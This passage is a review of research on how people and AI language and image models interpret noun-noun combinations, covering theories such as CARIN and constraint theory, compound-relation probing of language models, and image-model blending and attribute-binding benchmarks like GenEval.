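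Two other findings raise doubts about CARIN. In *Human and Automatic Interpretation of Romanian Noun Compounds* (2024), people who labeled the relations in Romanian phrases often disagreed, and they chose "none" more often than any listed relation. The list may have been poor, but CARIN requires one that covers most phrases. *Semantic Relation Priming Is Not Constituent-Specific* examined brain activity when a phrase used the same relation as an earlier phrase. The effect of repeating the relation did not depend on one particular noun, which is hard to reconcile with the special role CARIN gives to the modifier.

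### Are properties a last resort?

If people interpret a phrase through properties only when no relation works, they should prefer a relational interpretation whenever a sensible one exists. Hampton, Francis and Robson tested this in *Imagery and the Interpretation of Ambiguous Noun-Noun Combinations* with phrases such as "ox rope", which could mean a strong rope or a rope for use with oxen. They asked 20 students to write the first meaning they thought of, as fast as possible. Another 20 read each word carefully, tried to form an image and then wrote the best meaning.

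Students who were hurried gave an average of 12.6 relational and 8.0 property interpretations for 25 phrases, while students who were not hurried gave 3.4 relational and 14.4 property interpretations. CARIN can explain why the hurried students favored relational interpretations, but not why the other group favored property ones, because relational interpretations were just as available to that group.

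The slower group differed from the hurried one in both time and imagery, so a second experiment separated these two factors. People chose between two ready-made interpretations of each of 22 phrases under three sets of instructions. The averages below include only answers given under the first set of instructions each person received, since earlier instructions could influence later answers.

| Instructions | Relational | Property |
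|---|---|---|
| Work as fast as possible | 13.1 | 6.4 |
| No time limit | 9.5 | 9.3 |
| Take time and picture each noun | 7.5 | 11.4 |

Both time pressure and imagery seem to matter. But when the researchers included the answers from all three sets, the difference between the first two rows was too small to rule out chance. Hampton and colleagues favour Wisniewski's theory, though they note that it allows for this reversal without predicting it. They suggest that people can use a relation like "for" without thinking much about the modifier, but have to think about oxen to remember that they are strong.

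### Why feather luggage is light

Zachary Estes and Sam Glucksberg agreed with Wisniewski that people can arrive at a property interpretation without first failing to find a relation. But in 2000 they argued that people don't need to compare the whole concepts either. In their theory, a property interpretation requires a modifier with a salient property, meaning one that readily comes to mind, and a head with a dimension for which that property is relevant. Feathers are known for being light, and weight matters for luggage, so people interpret "feather luggage" as light luggage. They are unlikely to interpret "feather storage" as light storage, because weight doesn't matter for storage.

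The 2021 paper on asymmetric mechanisms describes a similar contrast. People quickly took "feather blanket" to mean a light blanket, but they found "feather soup" harder to interpret as a light soup. The paper also describes a parallel pattern for relations, which depend more on the head. Blankets cover things, so people quickly understood "dish blanket" as a blanket that covers dishes. They had more trouble with "oxygen blanket", because oxygen is hard to cover.

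This theory explains why "feather luggage" works even though feathers and luggage have little in common. It also explains why "robin snake" is awkward. Robins are best known for their red breasts, but snakes have no obvious place for one.

The 2021 paper tested what happens in people's minds during the two kinds of interpretation. In its first experiment, 200 American adults read phrases that suggested either a property, like "feather luggage", or a relation, like "piano blanket". Right after interpreting a phrase, they decided whether a string of letters was a real word. People usually do this faster for words related to something they have just thought about.

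After a property interpretation, people recognised words for the modifier's property, such as "light", faster than words for the head's usual property, such as "heavy". After a relational interpretation, they recognised words like "piano" and "cover" about equally fast. This fits the idea that a property interpretation replaces part of the head concept, while a relational one keeps both concepts whole. A second experiment found this pattern only when people had finished combining the nouns, so just reading them was not enough to cause it.

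### Three constraints

Costello and Keane wanted to explain why one phrase can have many meanings. In their constraint theory, a single process builds possible interpretations from the properties of both concepts and keeps those that best satisfy three constraints.

The diagnosticity constraint, which the 1997 paper calls "inclusion", requires an interpretation to use properties that distinguish each concept from similar ones. "A prickly fish" is a better interpretation of "cactus fish" than "a green fish", because many plants are green but few are prickly. The plausibility constraint requires the properties to fit together in ways people know from experience. An angel pig should have wings on its torso, because winged things usually have them there. The informativeness constraint requires the phrase to add something new, so "a pencil made of wood" is a bad interpretation of "bed pencil".

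This theory predicts that phrases have more meanings when the head noun names a manufactured object, because such objects have functions in which other things can play different roles. An elephant gun might be a gun for shooting elephants or a gun that an elephant uses, whereas a snail has no comparable function. In the experiment, the Dublin students gave an average of 2.36 meanings to phrases whose heads were manufactured objects and 2.12 to phrases whose heads were natural things. The difference is small but fits the explanation, because 40 per cent of the meanings for manufactured heads involved a function, compared with 12 per cent for natural ones.

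In a reversal, the phrase refers to a kind of modifier instead of a kind of head. In an example from Wisniewski and Gentner, a plastic dog is a piece of plastic shaped like a dog. Costello and Keane argued that this is possible only if the modifier has the head's distinguishing properties, so the theory also predicts that reversals will usually be property interpretations. The students' answers confirmed this.

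The other theories mostly explain how people reach one acceptable meaning, so the experiment did not test them directly. Constraint theory could also accommodate much of what Estes and Glucksberg propose, because a property that distinguishes feathers from other things is often the one that readily comes to mind.

### What models know about relations

Most research on language models tests whether they can identify the relation between the nouns in a phrase. In *Investigating noun-noun compound relation representations in autoregressive large language models*, Kendrick, Ormerod and colleagues (2025) looked for information about this relation inside four small models that read from left to right. These models compute a vector for each token and update it in a series of steps called layers.

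The researchers used 300 phrases in groups of five. One group included "gas lamp", "battery lamp" and "cabin lamp". The first two share a relation, because each lamp uses the thing named by the modifier, but "cabin lamp" has a different one. If the models represent relations, their vector for "gas lamp" should be more similar to the one for "battery lamp" than to the one for "cabin lamp". The table shows the highest correlation in any layer between the similarity of two phrases' vectors and whether the phrases shared a relation.

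| Model | At the modifier | At the head | At the word after the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Phi-1 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

These correlations are all weak, but they are stronger once the model has read both nouns. Kendrick and colleagues suggest that the small correlation at the modifier may support CARIN, because the models may have learned which relations each modifier usually has.

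The correlation may arise simply because the model represents gas and batteries as more alike than gas and cabins. When the model has processed only "gas", its vector is the same whether the next word is "car" or "hose", although a gas car uses gas and a gas hose carries it. The correlation must therefore come from comparing different modifiers. Every theory discussed here is compatible with the idea that similar modifiers often have similar relations.

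In a second experiment, the researchers trained a simple program to predict how well 18 possible relations fitted a phrase, using ratings by 34 people and each model's vectors. For GPT-2 and the DeepSeek model, the predictions were better when the model processed the two nouns together rather than in separate sentences. For Phi-1 and Llama, this made little difference. Kendrick and colleagues think these two models had learned about the relations in training. Alternatively, the kind of thing each noun names may often be enough to guess the relation, as Maguire and colleagues argue about people.

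### Familiar and new compounds

*Conceptual Combination in Large Language Models* (2025), a study in the journal *Cognitive Science*, replaced compounds such as "snowman" with paraphrases such as "man made of snow" and measured how much this changed the vectors of two models, BERT and Llama 2 13B. The more plausible people considered a paraphrase, the less the vectors changed. The models were therefore sensitive to the implied relation between the nouns.

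The result was much weaker for new compounds, and older, simpler models did better on them. Ciapparelli's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Multiple Routes to Conceptual Combination*, reports the same contrast, with large language models clearly ahead on familiar compounds but behind on new ones. He concludes that these models struggle when they have to combine concepts instead of recalling a known meaning.

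The older models have an advantage here because their designers built them to combine the vectors of words. The version used by *Understanding Karma Police* can represent a new phrase as long as the modifier has occurred as a modifier before. The resulting vectors predicted how plausible people found a phrase. This method learns from a modifier's past uses, as people do according to CARIN, but it doesn't choose between named relations.

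The tests of BERT and Llama 2 may also underestimate what the models can do. They compare internal vectors, and a model might give a good answer if someone asked it what a phrase means. Rambelli, Chersoni and colleagues tried both approaches in 2024. They prompted models for the relation and also measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to a word or phrase:

surprisal(x) = −log P(x | context)

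A model that has learned the relation between two nouns should assign a higher probability to a correct paraphrase than to a wrong one. Kendrick and colleagues report that the models' success depended partly on how concrete the compounds were, and that the models had difficulty generalising to new compounds. Comparing vectors therefore does not seem to be the only source of this difficulty.

*Systematicity in GPT-3's Interpretation of Novel English Noun Compounds* (2022) found that interpretations by GPT-3, a model from 2020, closely matched people's for new phrases such as "stew skillet". The researchers then used made-up words and told the model whether each one named a natural thing or a manufactured one. They found no convincing evidence that GPT-3 used these general categories, so its success with real words may have come from knowing those particular words.

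*From chocolate bunny to chocolate crocodile* (2023) reports that GPT-3 interpreted new compounds better than people did, although Kendrick and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that GPT-3 struggled with them. The title's example, chocolate shaped like a crocodile, is a reversal like the plastic dog. GPT-3's answers often overlapped with text on the web, but copying it was less useful for new compounds. These findings are now mainly of historical interest, but tests of newer models need the same control with made-up words, because those models were trained on even more text.

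### The Two Word Test

Riccardi and Desai (2023), in *The Two Word Test*, asked models the more basic question of whether a phrase makes sense at all. Their test contains 1,768 noun pairs that people had already rated, some sensible, such as "baby boy", and some nonsensical, such as "goat sky". Models either rated from 0 to 4 how meaningful a phrase was or answered yes or no.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard all gave worse ratings than people did. GPT-4 did much better than the other two on the yes-or-no questions, but still worse than people. GPT-3.5 and Bard often accepted nonsense as meaningful. The University of South Carolina (2024) describes a later version of the study with newer models, including GPT-4-turbo. Desai said of the results that chatbots can fail at simple tasks even children can do. No retest with current models seems to have appeared, so we can't tell from these results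 how well today's models would do.

Someone can also accept a strange phrase because they have found a meaning for it. The Dublin students found about two meanings each for phrases like "river chair", and with similar effort someone could interpret "ball beach" as a beach for ball games. If a model accepts too many phrases, its answers may reflect whether a phrase could have a meaning, while people's reflect whether it sounds normal. The model's answers would still differ from people's in this task, but they wouldn't show that it can't combine the nouns.

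People make the opposite mistake when they have to answer quickly. In the experiment by Maguire and colleagues, participants rejected about a third of sensible phrases like "leather needle". A human-like model should therefore be less certain about "leather needle" than about "leather smell", even if it accepts both. The Two Word Test doesn't make this comparison.

### Which theory do the models fit?

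None of these results clearly favours one of the human theories. Most of the tests only cover relations, so they can't show whether a model finds properties by aligning concepts, matching a salient property to a dimension or applying constraints. The stronger signal after both nouns in Kendrick and colleagues' study is more consistent with the view that the two nouns interact than with CARIN's emphasis on the modifier. But a model that processes text from left to right can't represent the whole phrase until it reaches the head, so we would expect a stronger signal at that point under any theory.

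No published study seems to have directly compared how often models and people choose relational and property interpretations of the same phrases. The closest is probably *Meaning creation in novel noun-noun compounds* (2023), which collected people's free interpretations of phrases such as "devil salary". GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa could predict which phrases people could interpret and, to some extent, which they found harder. The models were not sensitive to finer grammatical differences between the interpretations.

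Researchers could test this choice with phrases from the human experiments. Those experiments suggest that a model asked for its first interpretation of "ox rope" should often choose a rope for oxen. If it is told to picture an ox and a rope before answering, it should choose a strong rope more often. But a model that answers immediately isn't under time pressure as a person is, so the effect of the imagery instruction would be the better test.

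To test the theory of Estes and Glucksberg, researchers could measure how much "feather" raises the probability of the words "weighs very little", which we can call w:

D = [ln P(w | feather luggage) − ln P(w | luggage)] − [ln P(w | feather storage) − ln P(w | storage)]

If "feather" has the same effect on every noun, D will be zero. If the model takes "feather" to mean light when it modifies "luggage" but not when it modifies "storage", D will be positive. Wisniewski's theory could also explain a positive D, since luggage has a weight that people can compare with a feather's. To separate the two theories, researchers would have to vary how similar the nouns are while keeping the modifier's property equally salient and equally relevant to the head. Wisniewski's theory predicts that property interpretations become more common as similarity rises, but Estes and Glucksberg's theory does not.

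The wording of a model's property interpretations could also show whether it transfers properties as people do. If it does, it should describe a robin snake's red patch in a way that suits a snake's body, and describe a fork spoon's prongs as short enough that the utensil still works as a spoon.

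## What do image models draw when a prompt joins two concepts?

Drawing a robin snake with a red breast requires deciding where on the snake the red goes, which a verbal description can leave open. Pictures can therefore show details of a combination that a short verbal answer leaves out.

Human research suggests three predictions about these pictures, though the psychologists did not make them about image models. First, people usually interpret new noun pairs through a relation or a property, and rarely as hybrids. A model that draws "robin snake" many times should often draw a snake eating a robin, and rarely an animal that is half robin. Second, the hybrids it does draw should mostly join similar concepts, because people combine concepts by matching their parts and dimensions. A lion's head corresponds to a cat's head, but to no part of a piece of broccoli. Third, when a property moves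 to a new object, the model should reshape it to fit, as people do when they imagine a fork spoon with shortened prongs.

No published experiment seems to have tested the first prediction directly. Existing studies either test whether models recognise familiar compounds or make a model mix two separate prompts. Researchers could test the prediction by having a model draw Costello and Keane's phrases and asking people to sort the pictures by type of interpretation.

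### Recognising compound nouns

*Do Vision-Language Models Understand Compound Nouns?* (Kumar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) introduced Compun, a test of 400 common compounds. Each comes with a picture of the compound and a picture of each noun alone. Given "snow ball", a model has to choose the picture of a snowball over the pictures of snow and a ball.

The test is for vision-language models that compare texts and pictures by turning them into vectors and measuring how similar the vectors are. These models don't generate images, but one of them, CLIP, supplied the text encoder for early versions of Stable Diffusion, so its weaknesses could also affect the images Stable Diffusion generates.

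People chose correctly 96 per cent of the time, CLIP 78 per cent and the best of the other models 84 per cent, where guessing would give 33 per cent. CLIP's score fell to 41 per cent when Kumar and colleagues reversed the two nouns. They conclude that CLIP has some understanding of how the nouns are related, but it may just remember common phrases, since "snow ball" is familiar and "ball snow" is not. *From chocolate bunny to chocolate crocodile* points out that people can work out "chocolate crocodile" from what they know about chocolate bunnies, but Compun has no new compounds to test whether models can do the same.

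CLIP made the most mistakes on compounds like "coffee grain", where the picture clearly shows only one of the two nouns and the other acts like an adjective. The researchers see this as a specific weakness. But they compared the number of mistakes, not the error rate, and these compounds make up half the test, so the group's size may explain part of the result.

CLIP's score rose to 86.5 per cent when the researchers added GPT-4 captions that placed the compound in a scene. It fell to 12 per cent when CLIP had to pick the right picture from all those in the test. The human score applies only to the easy version with three pictures.

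### Mixing two prompts

Most research on blending in image models doesn't use phrases. In 2023, Simone Melzi and colleagues averaged the vectors of two prompts and gave the result to Stable Diffusion. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports that they concluded the space of these vectors partly captures blends without extra training.

Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, measured how often this method produces a blend. They made 1,000 random pairs of common nouns and mixed the vectors of each pair:

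e = r × e(A) + (1 − r) × e(B)

Here e(A) and e(B) are the encodings of prompts such as "a photo of a calf" and "a photo of a cave", and r is the first noun's share. Stable Diffusion drew ten pictures per pair, and a program used CLIP to check which of the two things each picture showed. When the nouns had equal shares, 62 per cent of the pairs produced at least two pictures showing both things. When one noun had only a 10 per cent share, about 20 per cent of the pairs did.

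Many of these pictures corresponded to relational or property interpretations rather than hybrids. "Calf" and "cave" produced a calf in a cave (relational), and "armour" and "spider" produced an armoured spider (property). Matsuhira and colleagues noticed that the model tended to draw scenes for things that people often photograph together, and to transfer textures when one noun could work as an adjective. The scenes fit Maguire and colleagues' view that people know which relations usually link two kinds of thing.

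But Matsuhira and colleagues did not count the two types, so we can't compare their shares with the human ones. The program may also have missed some real hybrids. In *Probing and Inducing Combinational Creativity in Vision-Language Models* (2025), models identified the original objects less precisely in artists' pictures that fused them than in pictures that replaced one with another.

### Which blends people prefer

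*Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* compared four ways of mixing two prompts in the same version of Stable Diffusion. Textual averages the prompts' vectors, as Melzi and colleagues did. Switch uses one prompt for the early steps, which set the overall shape, and the other for the later steps, which add detail. Alternate changes prompts at every step. UNet, named after the type of network that removes the noise, gives one prompt to the layers that compress the image and the other to the layers that rebuild it. The result often has the form of the first concept and the surface of the second.

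A hundred young adults ranked the four results for each of 22 concept pairs by how well they combined the two concepts. The table shows methods as tied if the difference between them could be due to chance.

| Type of pair | Example | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Similar things | Lion and cat | Switch and Textual level, then Alternate, then UNet |
| Different things | Turtle and broccoli | Switch, Alternate, UNet, Textual |
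| The two halves of a compound | Butter and fly | Switch, Alternate and UNet level, then Textual |
| A portrait and a painting | A portrait of a man and *The Scream* | Alternate, then Switch and UNet level, then Textual |
| Two landmarks | Leaning Tower of Pisa and Big Ben | Switch ahead of UNet, Alternate level with both, then Textual |

Averaging tied for first on pairs of similar things and came last on every other type of pair. It also did badly in *FreeBlend* (2025), which tested very dissimilar concepts. Fifty volunteers chose between four methods, and averaging, labelled Textual, got 6 of the 300 votes.

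These results fit the prediction that hybrids need similar concepts, but they are weak evidence for it. Participants only compared blends of the same pair, so they never judged whether the lion and cat made a better hybrid than the turtle and broccoli. The good result for averaging also depended heavily on one pair, a rabbit and a lion, for which more than half of the participants ranked averaging first. The researchers had picked the most appealing of ten pictures for each method before the ranking, so the rankings don't show how often a method fails.

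The order of the prompts also mattered. Reversing "peacock" and "eagle" could turn a peacock with an eagle's beak into an eagle with a peacock's plumage. This effect depends on when or where the researchers inserted each prompt, so although it resembles the difference between a head and a modifier, it doesn't show that the model would treat "peacock eagle" as a kind of eagle.

The prediction about reshaping is supported only by examples. UNet combined the Leaning Tower of Pisa and Big Ben into a round, tilted tower with a clock face, which put the clock on a building of a different shape. Other transfers were less apt. Given a portrait of a man and van Gogh's *Starry Night*, several methods made the man look like van Gogh, who does not appear in that painting. The model seems to have transferred something it associates with the artist rather than a property of the painting. A proper test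 would need people to draw the same combinations.

### Combinations that nobody asked for

Image models also combine concepts that the prompt keeps apart. *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2022) documented this in OpenAI's DALL-E 2. For "a bat is flying over a baseball stadium", 11 of 12 pictures showed both the animal and a baseball bat. Across 17 prompts with ambiguous words, about 80 per cent of the pictures showed both meanings. The researchers contrast this with human readers, who might choose either meaning of "bat" but not both at once.

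A word could also change how a second object looked. All 12 pictures for "a fish and a gold ingot" contained a golden fish, but none of the pictures for "a fish and an ingot" did. In six comparisons of this kind, the unwanted property appeared in 97 per cent of the pictures for the test prompts and 15 per cent of those for the control prompts.

In ten further comparisons, the word that affected how another object was drawn also named an object in the prompt. For "a seal is opening a letter", 10 of 12 pictures showed a sealed letter, compared with 1 of 12 when the researchers replaced "seal" with "large water mammal". Overall, the effect appeared in 92.5 per cent of pictures with the original word and 6.6 per cent with the replacement.

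The effect sometimes occurred without the ambiguous word. The prompt "a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site" produced both a bird and a construction crane, although it never mentioned a crane. Rassin and colleagues suggest that the model first turns descriptions into concepts and then draws those concepts.

These mistakes often resemble sensible interpretations of a different phrase. For "a zebra and a street", 10 of 12 pictures had a pedestrian crossing, as if the prompt had been "zebra street". The control prompt, "a zebra and a gravel street", was weak because gravel streets rarely have crossings anyway. "A horse and a street" would have shown more clearly whether the word "zebra" caused the crossings.

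The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke these errors, so the percentages don't measure how common they are in ordinary use. Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, found far less doubling in a larger study of 11 later models. Each model produced 50 pictures for each of 171 ambiguous words, and people judged about 95 per cent of the pictures free of doubled meanings.

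But the prompts for the later models were single words. Most of the DALL-E 2 prompts included a context that suited both meanings, such as a stadium, and only two of the 17 ambiguous words produced doubling without such a context. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that the later models would handle the bat and the stadium correctly. Neither study asked people to draw the same prompts.

### Blue bananas and iced coke

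A prompt can also describe something unusual, such as a blue banana. In the selective modification model, "blue" moves all of the banana's colour votes to blue, however strongly people associate bananas with yellow. An image model that worked this way would colour bananas blue as reliably as it colours cars blue.

Current evidence suggests that image models struggle to give an object the requested colour when they have learned to associate it with another. *NumColor* (2026), which presents a method for controlling exact colours, reports scores of only 36 per cent for fruits and vegetables and 47 per cent for animals. Other kinds of object scored higher in all the models tested. The paper attributes the gap to the models having learned that bananas are yellow and flamingos are pink. *GenColorBench* (2025), which supplied the test, likewise concludes that models confuse an object's identity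 with the colours they have learned for it.

The test covers over 400 colours, so some failures may be bananas drawn in the wrong shade of blue rather than in yellow. That would not explain why the same models do worse on fruit than on vehicles. No matched human drawings exist for these prompts, but people have no obvious difficulty colouring a banana blue when asked.

The same thing happens with objects. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, found that models asked for "a tea cup of iced coke" usually drew the drink in a glass. The prompt doesn't mention a glass, but iced coke usually comes in one. They used GPT-3.5 to find 499 such pairs of concepts, then checked 20 pictures of each. From the pairs with no correct pictures, they selected 173 in which a third, unmentioned concept seemed to cause the error.

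They then tried to fix the problem in SDXL by starting each picture with only the concept the model tended to leave out, and adding the full prompt later. This is close to the Switch method. The model now drew at least one correct picture for over half of the 173 pairs. It could therefore draw many of these combinations, but its usual procedure produced the familiar version instead.

Newer models do much better. In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on 113 of the same pairs. A vision-language model scored each picture from 0 to 1 for whether it showed both things in the right relation. The models averaged 0.80 to 0.90 on these unusual pairs and 0.92 to 0.99 on matching pairs that often occur together, such as a drink in its usual container. Every model did worse on the unusual pairs. These scores allow partial credit, so they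 aren't directly comparable with the earlier counts.

The gap was much larger when Lei and colleagues' prompts changed a law of nature and described the visible result. The same judge scored the best open model at 0.44 and the best closed one, Google's Nano Banana Pro, at 0.67, although both had scored at least 0.88 on the ordinary versions. The scoring exaggerates the drop somewhat, because a model got zero for the altered scene if it had failed the ordinary one.

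Replacing the names of objects or properties with descriptions raised the open models' scores by 0.01 to 0.09. The names therefore seem to bring in typical features, but they account for only a small part of the problem. In October 2026, *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* still reported difficulty getting clear pictures of unusual things from Gemini, though its count of rejected pictures also includes ambiguous or badly drawn ones.

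### How brown is a rotten mango?

"Rotten mango" implies a change of colour without naming the new colour. Simple selective modification would leave the mango yellow, but people know that fruit turns brown as it rots, just as they know that wooden spoons tend to be large.

*ColorConceptBench* (Ruan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured this in people and models with the same phrases. In the study, 168 designers coloured simple line drawings of 216 things, named with and without adjectives, for a total of 1,281 concepts. Five designers coloured each concept. The plain mango and the rotten mango, for example, had the same outline, so the designers could only show the difference through colour. Seven open image models then drew pictures for the same concepts.

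To compare the colours, the researchers used the earth mover's distance (EMD). It is the least work needed to turn one set of colours into another, where work is the share of colour moved multiplied by how different the two colours look. They divided each model's change by the human one:

sensitivity = EMD(model's mango, model's rotten mango) / EMD(people's mango, people's rotten mango)

In an invented example, people colour a mango all yellow and a rotten mango half brown, and yellow and brown are 40 units apart. The distance between the two mangoes is then 0.5 × 40 = 20. If a model makes only 35 per cent of the rotten mango brown, its distance is 0.35 × 40 = 14 and its sensitivity is 14 / 20 = 0.7.

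The models' average sensitivity was 0.78 for adjectives that describe a visible state, such as "rotten", and 0.69 for emotional ones, such as "lonely". The models therefore go beyond simple selective modification, as people do, but the noun's usual colour influences them more than it influences people. Larger models were no closer to people than smaller ones, and making the models follow the prompt more strictly generally didn't help.

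A large change can still be the wrong one. Qwen-Image had a sensitivity of 0.98 for visible states, but it could replace all the blue of a polluted lake with the colour of mud, whereas people kept some blue and added grey. SDXL had a sensitivity of 0.68, yet it turned a rotten apple a convincing brownish green.

Ruan and colleagues describe OmniGen2 as the model that resists adjectives, because it drew cosy and lonely cabins in almost the same colours. But OmniGen2's average sensitivity was higher than SDXL's for both kinds of adjective, so the cabins may not be representative.

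The human figures are also somewhat uncertain, because there were only five designers per concept. Two groups of that size would probably colour even the same plain mango somewhat differently, so part of the human change may be disagreement between designers rather than a response to "rotten". The study doesn't separate the two. Most of the designers also came from one cultural region, which matters more for colouring a lonely cabin than a rotten mango.

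## How often do image models give an attribute to the wrong object?

When a model draws a rotten mango, it can't give the brown to the wrong object because the prompt names only one. If the prompt asks for a green bus and a purple microwave, the model also has to match each colour to the right object. People with enough time to draw this scene would presumably get both colours right almost every time, so a model with human-like concepts should too. This is an inference, because nobody seems to have asked people to draw the prompts that researchers use to test models.

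Most tests report how many pictures match the whole prompt rather than counting binding errors directly. A picture can also fail because an object is missing, the number of objects is wrong, or an object has a colour the prompt doesn't mention.

### Relations in 2022

*Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation* (Conwell and Ullman, 2022) tested DALL-E 2 on relations rather than attributes. The study used 75 prompts, such as "a box on a knife", covering 15 relations, and generated 18 images for each prompt. It then asked 169 people to pick out the images that matched the prompt, and on average they picked 22 per cent. They picked 87 per cent of the images for "a child touching a bowl" but 11 per cent for "a monkey touching an iguana", so the model probably relied more on familiar scenes than on an understanding of "touching".

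Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, gave DALL-E 3 the same prompts, with some rewording to satisfy its content rules. It did better than DALL-E 2 on every relation. For "on", "near" and "in", people accepted over 80 per cent of DALL-E 3's pictures, compared with less than 40 per cent of DALL-E 2's.

The researchers also reversed some prompts, for example by having a rabbit chase a tiger. This is close to a binding test, because the image has to show the right animal chasing and the right one fleeing. DALL-E 3 did worse on the reversed prompts, especially for "chasing", "on" and "in". Reversal made almost no difference for "near" and "touching", where the order of the objects barely affects the meaning. DALL-E 3 also did poorly on most prompts that combined two relations.

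In these experiments, people only judged the pictures. Fu and colleagues compared people directly with five vision-language models on a different task, working out a visual rule from examples, such as whether two shapes are the same. People outperformed every model. Both people and models did worse when the rule involved more objects, but the models' accuracy was much lower, and with six objects four of them were no better than chance.

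### GenEval and its scoring program

GenEval, a test from 2023, has 553 prompts in six categories: one object, two objects, one coloured object, several objects of one kind, two objects in a given position, and two objects that each have their own colour. Only the last category, called colour attribution, tests binding.

A program scores the pictures. An object detector finds the objects and separates them from the background, and CLIP then classifies the colour of each one. To check positions, the program compares the boxes that the detector draws around the objects.

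Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) note in *GenEval 2* that the program originally agreed with people on 83 per cent of pictures. They later had three people judge every picture from eight models, six of which appear below.

| Model | Correct according to the program | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| SDXL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
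| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

The gap grew because the detector was trained on an older collection of photographs, which newer models' pictures resemble less and less. In one case it labelled a correctly drawn toothbrush as a bird. The program can also reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table because the boxes around the two objects overlap too much.

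When a language model first rewrote the prompts in more detail, people accepted 96.7 per cent of Gemini's pictures, which leaves about 18 failures in the whole test. Even if all of those were among the 100 colour attribution prompts, Gemini would have got about 82 of the 100 right. Simple prompts with two coloured objects are therefore largely a solved problem.

### How much of the failure was binding?

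GenEval's categories also make it possible to estimate how much harder two colours are than one. Suppose that a second coloured object causes no confusion. The model then only has to draw both objects and get each colour right:

expected score = P(both objects present) × P(right colour for one object)²

*Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) lists published GenEval scores by category. The expected scores below are calculated from that list and don't appear in the paper.

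| Model | Both objects present | One object in the right colour | Two colours, expected | Two colours, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 51% | 85% | 37% | 17% |
| SDXL | 74% | 85% | 53% | 23% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 94% | 89% | 74% | 60% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 81% | 74% | 44% | 47% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 92% | 92% | 78% | 61% |
| Qwen-Image | 92% | 88% | 71% | 77% |

The two oldest models scored less than half of what they would have if they had never mixed up the objects' attributes, which suggests that binding was a serious problem for them. Among the newer models, Qwen-Image and FLUX.1-dev show no such shortfall, but GPT-Image-1 does. FLUX.1-dev still failed on more than half of the prompts, but these failures can be fully explained by objects it left out and colours it also got wrong when drawing a single object.

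These figures include the scoring program's mistakes, and the objects and colours in one category may be harder to draw than those in another. But Shahabadi, Sepasian and colleagues (2025), in *Infinity and Beyond*, ran the test themselves and got similar results. By the same calculation, SDXL's expected score for two colours in their test was 49 per cent, and its actual score was 21 per cent. Infinity-8B, a 2025 model, scored 77 per cent against an expected 74.

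In *Draw and Tell*, Khan, Chen and Song (2026) trained two versions each of two small models and examined the colour attribution prompts where the program accepted one version's picture and rejected the other's. Of the 148 rejected pictures, 44 (about 30 per cent) showed leakage or a swap, with an object in the colour meant for the other one. Another 61 had some other wrong colour, and 43 lacked an object. These counts are uncertain because a language model that compared the pictures agreed with the program's choice in only 79 of the 148 cases.

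GenEval can also count binding errors under other categories. Khan and colleagues examined 87 failures on position prompts in a similar way. Only nine showed two separate objects in the wrong places. In 52, the model had not kept the objects separate, and in 13 of these it had fused them. One picture for a chair to the left of a zebra showed a chair with a zebra print. GenEval counts this as a position error, but it is the same error as the striped clam.

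### What happens in longer prompts?

GenEval had become too easy, so Kamath and colleagues wrote GenEval 2. Its 800 prompts each have three to ten elements, which can be objects, attributes, numbers or relations. "Three pink pigs", for example, has three elements. People checked half of the pictures and marked each element that was correct. The table shows the results without rewriting.

| Model | Objects | Attributes | Actions | Numbers | Positions |
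|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 55.1% | 30.4% | 17.8% | 22.3% | 11.7% |
| SDXL | 74.1% | 42.4% | 28.9% | 28.7% | 16.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 88.4% | 68.3% | 44.4% | 55.6% | 37.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 99.1% | 85.6% | 71.1% | 70.3% | 60.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 99.0% | 91.4% | 86.7% | 70.1% | 70.2% |

Gemini got fewer than one in ten attributes wrong, compared with about three in ten numbers and positions. Kamath and colleagues report that many of the attribute errors came from mixing up the attributes of different objects. Others were simply wrong colours or materials, so less than 9 per cent of Gemini's attributes went to the wrong object.

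The checklist can miss leakage. If the prompt is "a red bicycle and a sheep" and the sheep is also red, all three elements are still correct. The golden fish that DALL-E 2 drew beside a gold ingot would also pass the checklist.

Gemini got 84.4 per cent of all elements right but only 31.0 per cent of whole prompts. This looks like a failure to combine elements, but small independent errors also add up. If every element had the same 84.4 per cent chance of being right, regardless of the others, a prompt with n elements would be right with probability 0.844ⁿ. There are equally many prompts of each length, so the expected score for whole prompts is a simple average:

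(0.844³ + 0.844⁴ + … + 0.844¹⁰) / 8 ≈ 0.36

Independent errors would therefore produce most of the fall from 84 to 31 per cent. Kamath and colleagues don't make this calculation, but they report results for each length, which allow a closer check.

| Elements in the prompt | Whole prompt correct | Expected from independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 60% |
| 4 | 58% | 51% |
| 5 | 42% | 43% |
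| 6 | 36% | 36% |
| 7 | 18% | 31% |
| 8 | 20% | 26% |
| 9 | 12% | 22% |
| 10 | 4% | 18% |

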